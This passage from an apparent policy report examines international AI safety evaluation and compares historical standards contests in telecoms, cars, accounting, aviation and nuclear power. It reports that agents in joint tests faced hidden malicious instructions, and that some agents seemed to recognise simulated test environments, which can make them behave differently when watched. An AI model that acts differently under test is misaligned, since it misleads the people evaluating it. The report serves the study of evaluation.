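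Categories this broad make overlap easy to find, but they can separate duties that belong together. Dhiman's table has no row for testing. It puts Article 9, which contains the duty to test, under risk assessment, and Article 15, which sets out the accuracy and cybersecurity that the tests should demonstrate, under robustness. A company working through one row at a time could easily miss the connection.

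Dhiman worked alone and illustrated the method with two invented cases, a tool that prioritises medical scans and a credit-scoring system. Dhiman did not measure how much duplicated work a crosswalk removes in a real company, leaving that for future research. The tables also need constant maintenance, since the EU changed its deadlines in 2026 and NIST is revising its framework. Dhiman has published a machine-readable version to make updates easier. Dhiman also acknowledges that all three texts only partly cover general-purpose models and AI agents, where a good crosswalk would be most useful.

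### Do crosswalks put off agreement?

Economists who treat crosswalks as converters object that good ones remove the pressure to agree on a single standard. The earlier game between two blocs shows how. Each bloc gets 4 from its own standard, 2 from the other's, and an extra g, here 2.5, if both use the same one. If A keeps its standard, B gets 4 by staying separate and 4.5 by joining, so it joins. A crosswalk that gives each bloc an extra 1 while their standards differ raises B's payoff from staying separate to 5, so B stays separate. The blocs then get 10 in total, compared with 11 under a single standard.

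However, the blocs might not have agreed without the crosswalk either. If each holds out for its own standard, as in the version of the game where they choose at random, each gets 4.25 on average, compared with a guaranteed 5 under the crosswalk.

Crosswalks can also make a later merger easier. Part of the cost of giving up a standard is rewriting guidance and retraining auditors. If years of using a crosswalk bring the two sets of records into a similar form, that cost might fall from 2 to 1. B would then get 5.5 by joining and 5 by staying separate, so the blocs would merge after all.

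Europe's management standard fits this more hopeful account. It takes many of its definitions from ISO and IEC, and an annex matches its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, so a future committee would find it easier to write a common text. But neither side has promised to write one, and fewer companies will have a reason to ask for one as they get used to the annex.

### The institutes' network

The closest thing to a shared method for testing advanced models comes from a network of government institutes. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

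The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member and took no part in the joint tests, although two of the tests included Mandarin.

The network has published three joint tests, a list of points on which its members agree, and a guide to automated testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found no joint test by the whole network after July 2025. Smaller groups have continued joint testing. Singapore's AI safety institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak data during 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Some agents completed a task correctly but mishandled the data.

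### Same model, different scores

In the first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model's scores on school maths problems differed by more than 5 percentage points between institutes. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. About 60 per cent of the errors in Singapore's first result had come from the test, not the model.

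The teams also gave the model reading comprehension questions, including some the text didn't answer, to see whether it would make up an answer. This time each team chose its own prompts.

| Institute | Worked examples in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

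No team had made a mistake, but with a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. Two countries that share questions and a pass mark can therefore still reach opposite verdicts, so they also need to agree on how hard testers should try.

In February 2025, the network tested the open-weight models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore ran the tests, a third AI model graded the answers, and institutes with native speakers checked the grades (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

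The AI grader was too lenient on the Japanese answers. In one set of 400 answers from one model, it accepted 359 (90 per cent), while the human checkers accepted 319 (80 per cent). The checkers could see the AI's grades, so the real gap may be larger.

Translating the tests didn't make them equivalent either. A question about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright on Eliot's work had expired in Canada in 2016.

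### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the US didn't take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore led tests on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The tools were simulated, so the agents couldn't send real money. One agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent. Two AI graders disagreed with the human checkers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

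A higher safety score sometimes only meant that a model was less capable. Agents were better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text than in English text. The Canadian team thought this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

In separate cybersecurity tests, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models with different settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process hardly helped, and neither did changing its instructions. The number of attempts at each task mattered much more. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in only some of its ten attempts, and the other did this on 39. An institute that tried each task once could therefore get quite a different score if it repeated the test. Five attempts removed most of this uncertainty, and another five added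 little.

The test environment also had faults. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts on those tasks and 40 per cent of the other's. Governments use such tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, and failures caused by a broken environment can make a model look safer than it is.

A country that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three exercises, and the institutes that led them also ran the models and wrote the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the 2025 test, but on the public record neither Kenya nor Canada has run a model in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether this was their choice. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya, the member best placed to notice errors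 in Kiswahili, had little control over the grading tools. If the network's members began to accept one another's results, countries in Kenya's position would have to accept reports that they couldn't check by rerunning the test.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in early 2026, reports that the network's members agreed evaluators should state the purpose of a test, report uncertainty, and describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. Members had not settled how flexible report templates should be or which details to keep secret.

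NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's guide, addresses the problem from the first joint test. It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way but allows them to change the prompts when they want to find the most a model can do. This is sensible, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. But two institutes that follow the guide can still get different scores, as the American and British teams did with the reading questions. The guide asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt, so that others can at least see why the scores differ.

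The guide covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out the subjects that matter most for frontier models: agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, and how to interpret results. Members plan more work on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Why recognition is hard for frontier models

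Faveri and colleagues recommend that governments write standards first, then build ways to verify compliance, and connect their systems across borders last. Their timetable for the public sector is five years. This could work for hiring tools, since a regulator can check a foreign laboratory by retesting some of the products it has approved. If one in ten of those approvals is wrong, a regulator that retests 20 has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, but one that retests 5 has only a 41 per cent chance. A laboratory may approve hundreds of hiring tools but only a few frontier models, so regulators would have much less evidence for trusting its approvals of frontier models.

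Secrecy further limits the evidence. Test questions have to stay out of training data, and publishing questions about weapons may be dangerous. The Canadian institute recommends disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding weapons data and ways around safeguards. A foreign government would then know how the test worked but not whether the questions were good. The American review of cyber abilities uses classified benchmarks, which reveal even less. Sharing a score can also be sensitive because it shows another government what the model can do.

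Another weakness of tests for dangerous abilities is that developers benefit from low scores. In the first joint test, the American team put extra work into prompts and measured a reading score 5 to 9 points higher than the other teams did. An institute that put as little work as those other teams into a weapons test would probably understate the danger. Under mutual recognition, a developer could forum-shop by taking its model to the least skilled institute, and every other member would have to accept the result, even if the institute had tested the model honestly.

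Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In at least seven English-language cases in the 2025 exercise, an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a social security number, did so and added a warning to use such simulations responsibly. If it complied because it thought nothing was real, the test would make it look less safe than it is. Another model might behave better because it suspects a test. Two institutes could ask the same questions in simulations of different quality and get different results, with no easy way to tell which was closer to real use.

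Governments could build some trust in each other's testing by using open-weight models, which any institute can download. Two institutes could each run their own secret test on the same ten models and exchange only the scores. If they ranked the models in much the same order, each would have some reason to believe the other's report on a model it couldn't access. But that evidence would be weakest for dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

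## How standards contests ended in other industries

Governments and companies have argued over standards in many industries, often for decades, and most of those arguments have ended or settled into a stable pattern. Three well-known contests, over internet protocols, mobile phones and wireless encryption, were about compatibility. Standards for car safety, company accounts and civil aviation are closer to AI safety standards because they mostly govern how products and companies must behave.

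### Internet protocols

In the 1980s two sets of standards competed to connect the world's computers. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design behind TCP/IP in 1974, and contractors for ARPA, the US defence research agency, developed it. An ISO committee began work on its rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), in 1977. No treaty required anyone to use either, but IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* reports that governments across Europe, North America and Asia committed themselves to OSI. In 1988 the US Commerce Department told federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

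The ISO committee published its basic model in 1984. Its computer engineers wanted the network to route each packet of data separately, while its telephone engineers wanted a fixed connection for each exchange. They compromised by including both, which made the standards bigger and more complex. ISO also sold its standards on paper, while anyone could use the rival TCP/IP standards for free. By the mid-1990s, about 18 years after ISO had started work on its standards, TCP/IP was the de facto world standard.

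Government support also helped TCP/IP win. ARPA paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, and from 1 January 1983 it required its contractors to use TCP/IP to stay connected. Chiappa (2013), an internet engineer, found the IEEE Spectrum history mostly accurate but thought it paid too little attention to TCP/IP's early lead in users, which public money had helped create. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold networking products to large organisations.

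The informal engineers had trouble with procedure as well. In 1992 their leaders recommended an OSI protocol to fix the internet's addressing limits, and the members revolted. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who was on the engineers' steering group, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. He thinks the protocol had a reasonable chance until a board picked it before the community had finished comparing the options. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, first took his standards to the same engineers. *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet* (Simcoe, 2015) describes how Berners-Lee grew frustrated with their pace and founded a separate consortium in 1994.

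### Mobile phones

European telephone administrations began work on a common digital standard in 1982, because many phones stopped working when their owners crossed a border. In 1987 network operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum promising to use the resulting standard, GSM. Although the memorandum wasn't a treaty, a European directive reserved radio frequencies for GSM. When the United States allocated new frequencies in 1994, it let operators choose their own standards. They used four, including GSM and CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm promoted.

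Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993, over a year before the United States finished its first auction of the new frequencies. Yet CDMA, a rival standard, succeeded. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, explain that customers of different networks can call each other as long as the networks interconnect, so customers lose little by belonging to a less popular standard. An earlier preliminary draft by the same economists, *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* (2001), compared 25 developed countries between 1994 and 1999 and found no sign that rival digital standards slowed the spread of mobile phones. The published article left out that comparison and treated the question as open.

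Europe and Japan hoped the third generation of mobile networks would use one design worldwide, but *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the plan failed. The European Community told operators to launch by the end of 2002, and all of them missed the date. In January 2003 the design that European operators and policymakers favoured had 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while its CDMA-based rival had almost 32 million.

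The split ended with the fourth generation, completing a 26-year move to a common standard. Verizon, a large American CDMA operator, chose LTE, the successor to the GSM family, in late 2007. Fortune's *The battle over next generation cellular networks* (2007) reports that one reason was roaming with Vodafone, the British company that owned a large stake in Verizon and had already picked LTE. Urgent Communications' *Verizon Wireless chooses LTE for its 4G migration* adds that the two companies' different technologies had caused friction between them. Qualcomm had its own fourth-generation design but couldn't find a buyer and gave up in November 2008 (Zeman 2008).

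Marukawa argues that better chips have cut the cost of switching between mobile standards to a minimum, so winning a standards war matters less to a firm or a country.

### WAPI against Wi-Fi

The IEEE, an engineers' professional association, wrote the Wi-Fi standards, whose early encryption was easy to break. China's industry ministry formed a group in 2001 to write an alternative, WAPI. In late 2003 China banned wireless equipment that didn't use it, then gave foreign companies until June 2004 to comply. The government treated WAPI's algorithm as a state secret and shared it with only eleven Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have needed an agreement with one of those companies, a competitor, to make their products. No treaty backed either standard, but American officials and companies argued that the ban broke WTO rules.

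*WAPI* (Gao, 2008) describes how the ban collapsed. Intel said it had no plans to sell WAPI chips, and three senior American officials wrote to Beijing. In April 2004 China suspended the requirement indefinitely, and the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-tech exports. China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC as a proposed international standard. In March 2006 only 8 of the 30 countries voting on WAPI supported it, while 24 of 31 supported the IEEE's improved encryption. The IEEE's supporters could point to more than 200 million devices that could already use its encryption.

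Gao considers WAPI more secure than the Wi-Fi encryption it was meant to replace. But some ISO members worried about hidden back doors, which they couldn't rule out without seeing the algorithm. China had reason to complain about the process, since the United States had refused visas to three of the five Chinese delegates before a meeting in 2004. CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) reports the Chinese group's accusation that its rivals had lied to voters.

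WAPI survived mostly as a domestic requirement. China later allowed Wi-Fi in mobile phones that also supported WAPI, according to Shanghai Daily's *Wi-Fi rules relaxed for cell phones*. WAPI won a majority in a second international vote in January 2010, but the Linux Wireless wiki reports little evidence of its use outside China. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a report for the USCC, an American congressional commission, concludes that China's home-grown standards have generally failed in the market but have been useful in trade disputes.

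### Car safety

Two systems of car safety rules have coexisted since the 1960s. Under a 1958 UN treaty, national authorities approve each type of vehicle or part before sale, and other members that apply the same UN regulation must accept the approval. Members choose which regulations to apply. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Uzbekistan opted out of eleven when it joined in October 2025. The United States never joined the treaty. Under a 1966 law, its federal government writes its own standards and carmakers certify that their cars meet them. The regulator tests some cars already on sale and can order recalls.

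UN and American car safety rules differ in small ways that add up. UN rules require amber rear indicators, while American rules also allow red ones. American crash tests include unbelted dummies, a legacy of the years when few Americans wore seat belts.

A second treaty, which the United States ratified in 1999, lets both camps write global technical regulations together. It doesn't oblige any country to accept foreign approvals, and the regulations may set different levels of strictness for countries that need them. In August 2025 the United States and the EU announced that they intended to accept each other's car standards, but the announcement didn't itself change either side's law.

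Regulators have done better with self-driving cars. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States jointly proposed global rules in March 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *United States of America*. The UN adopted the first such rules on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027. They require manufacturers to test thoroughly, submit their safety management to audits, keep monitoring their cars and record data, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Agreement was probably easier because few countries had detailed rules to give up. The example is encouraging for AI, although self-driving cars are physical products that regulators can stop at the border.

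### Company accounts

Two private boards write most of the world's accounting rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, founded in 1973, writes the American rules, US GAAP. The London-based International Accounting Standards Board, whose predecessor was founded the same year, writes the international rules, IFRS. Regulators, not treaties, make both sets of rules binding. The EU, for example, has required listed companies to use IFRS since 2005. More than 140 jurisdictions now require IFRS for most or all listed companies, but the United States still requires its own to use US GAAP.

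The same business can report different profits under US GAAP and IFRS. Suppose a shop buys one lamp for $10 and later an identical one for $14, then sells one for $20. Under US GAAP, it may assume it sold the newer lamp and report a profit of $6. IFRS bans that method, so the shop could report $10 by assuming it sold the older one, or $8 by averaging the two costs.

In 2002 the American and international accounting boards agreed to bring their rules together. In 2007 the American securities regulator stopped requiring foreign companies that use IFRS to convert their figures to US GAAP, which removed much of the cost of having two systems for the companies most likely to complain about it. In 2008 the regulator proposed a path that could have moved American companies to IFRS from 2014, but the switch never happened. The boards issued almost identical rules on revenue in 2014 but ended up with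 different rules on leases and bad loans. After 53 years there are still two systems, and recognition runs mainly in one direction.

### Civil aviation

Aviation once had rival treaties. European governments led the Paris Convention of 1919, and governments in the Americas wrote the Havana Convention of 1928. The United States ratified only the Havana Convention. In December 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which required its members to withdraw from the other two. It took effect in 1947, and 193 states now belong.

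The Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose Council adopts minimum standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that departs from a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Members must accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum standards.

Powerful states added their own enforcement. Since 1992 the United States has checked whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from countries that fail can't add flights to the United States. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. ICAO began compulsory audits of its members in 1999.

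Aviation safety standards are uniform only up to an international minimum. The United States and the EU still certify new aircraft designs separately, though they accept much of each other's work. Trust between regulators weakened after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model two days before the United States did, and European regulators ran their own review before letting it fly again, ten weeks after the Americans did.

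### Nuclear safety as a contrast

A nuclear accident can also harm people in other countries, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, is much weaker than the Chicago Convention. Members must have a regulator and report every three years to a meeting where other members question them. The treaty sets no numerical limits and provides for no inspectors or penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes detailed safety standards, but the treaty doesn't make them binding.

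Nuclear plant operators built a separate system. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends engineers from other companies to examine each plant and report confidentially to its managers. American operators had set up a similar body after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance.

Peer review examines a plant's daily work more closely than a meeting of governments can, but the public can't read the results. Japan belonged to the treaty and the owner of Fukushima belonged to the operators' association, yet neither membership prevented the 2011 accident there. Switzerland later proposed a stricter treaty requiring safety upgrades to old reactors, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

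### What the outcomes have in common

*Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) provides a framework that helps to compare the six contests. It classifies contests by how much the parties want any common standard and how attached each one is to its own. If both are high, the result is a conflict. If everyone wants a common standard and hardly cares which, the parties have a coordination problem. If each side is attached to its own standard and has little interest in a common one, Besen and Saloner call the case "private goods" and expect a stalemate unless a dominant firm or a government steps in.

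| Case | Type of problem | Network effect | Treaty backing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet protocols | Conflict | Very strong | None | One standard after about 18 years |
| Mobile phones | Conflict | Moderate, because networks interconnect | None, but European law backed GSM | Several standards, then one after 26 years |
| WAPI and Wi-Fi | Conflict | Strong | None | One standard in practice after about 5 years |
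| Car safety | Private goods | Weak | For the UN rules | Two systems after 60 years |
| Company accounts | Private goods | Moderate, because investors compare companies | None | Two systems after 53 years |
| Civil aviation | Coordination on a minimum | Strong, because both ends of a route must accept the aircraft | For the winner | One minimum after 28 years |

The compatibility contests all ended with one standard, and engineers dominated the committees that wrote the winning standards. But industry had government help in every case. ARPA paid for TCP/IP, a European directive gave GSM its frequencies, and American diplomats helped defeat WAPI. Formal approval mattered less than a working product that many people already used, as OSI's backers discovered.

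Two of the three safety and conduct regimes are still split between two standards. Treaty backing doesn't explain the difference, because treaties backed both the single aviation regime and one side of the divided car regime. The network effect fits better, since the three cases where it was strong or very strong all ended with one standard. This is also a reason not to treat aviation as an exception simply because it concerns safety, since an airline loses far more than a carmaker when two countries' rules don't match.

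Six cases can't prove much. Four of them ended with one standard, including all three compatibility cases, but that overlap would occur by chance one time in five if the type of problem made no difference. The pattern also depends on the date, and would have looked weaker in 2003, when mobile phones still counted as divided.

### What aviation had that cars lacked

A carmaker can usually afford to meet two sets of rules. Suppose that adapting and retesting a model for a second system costs $50 million. That adds $100 per car if the company sells 500,000 of them, but $10,000 per car if it sells 5,000, in which case it sells the model only at home. Separate rules leave some buyers with fewer models to choose from, but large manufacturers can tolerate this.

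An airline can't keep a separate aircraft for each country it visits, because one aircraft may land in several in a day. Without a common minimum standard, 193 states would need 18,528 separate agreements to cover every pair. Each state could also turn away an unsafe aircraft, which made membership valuable and gave states some reason to follow the rules.

Timing helped as well. The drafters met in 1944, when airlines were still small and the war had interrupted most civilian flying. The United States built most of the Allies' transport aircraft and wanted open routes, so the strongest state had a reason to support common technical rules. By the time American and European regulators began writing rules together for ordinary cars, each side had spent decades building its laws and factories around its own system.

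The Chicago Convention also did not require full uniformity. A state can declare that its rules differ from the international standards and remain a member, but other states may then refuse its aircraft. Car treaties have opt-outs too, but an American carmaker that ignores the UN rules loses only some foreign sales.

### Which case AI safety resembles

These six contests are a limited guide to AI. All of them are famous, and industries that agreed quietly are less well documented, so the sample probably makes agreement look harder than it is. The compatibility cases all come from computing and telecommunications, so what looks like an effect of compatibility could be due to something else about those industries. The technologies also changed more slowly than AI. The quickest contest, which ended in WAPI's defeat, took about five years, longer than company safety frameworks for frontier AI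 have existed.

Management systems and risk reports most resemble accounting. Regulators and customers want documents they can compare, a company can prepare two sets of documents, and private boards can write much of the text. The main objection to this comparison is that accounting starts from transactions in money, which everyone can count, while two AI institutes can measure the same model and get different scores. Risk reports that look similar may therefore differ more in substance than two sets of accounts do.

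Hiring tools and ordinary chatbots are more like cars, because their harm is mostly local and sellers can adapt the product to each market. The comparison is weakest for rules about training, because their effects usually spread beyond one region, unlike those of a headlamp rule.

Shared test methods resemble early TCP/IP because a free method that works can spread before a committee finishes a better one. However, a computer that didn't use TCP/IP couldn't reach the internet, and developers face no comparable pressure to adopt any safety test. Test methods may fit better in another of Besen and Saloner's categories, "public goods", where everyone would benefit from a standard but nobody gains enough to pay for writing it. That would explain why government institutes do much of the work.

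WAPI, China's wireless security standard, is a precedent for national tests with secret content. Foreign governments couldn't check its algorithm, just as they can't read the American framework for reviewing frontier models. But WAPI lost to a rival with hundreds of millions of compatible devices, and no AI safety test has a comparable installed base. A secret national test could therefore last longer than WAPI did, at least in its own country.

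Supporters of a strong treaty on the most dangerous AI models would like to copy aviation. But a country can largely protect itself from an unsafe airliner by refusing to let it land, whereas banning an AI model protects the country much less. Refusing entry is therefore a weaker threat for AI, and gives other governments less reason to accept a common minimum standard.

Nuclear safety is a closer parallel to AI safety. Reactors and AI developers' data centres each sit in one country but can endanger others, and host governments guard them as strategic assets. Frontier AI developers already share some safety practices in a private forum, as nuclear operators do, and governments have so far preferred general duties to binding limits.

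The best argument against the nuclear comparison is that AI developers compete for the same customers, while reactor operators mostly sell electricity in separate markets. Reactor operators lose little by letting engineers from other companies inspect their plants, and they benefit from each other's safety because an accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them. A rival's engineer who examined a new AI model closely could learn things worth billions. Nuclear-style peer review of AI would therefore need skilled reviewers who don't work for competitors, and they are scarce.
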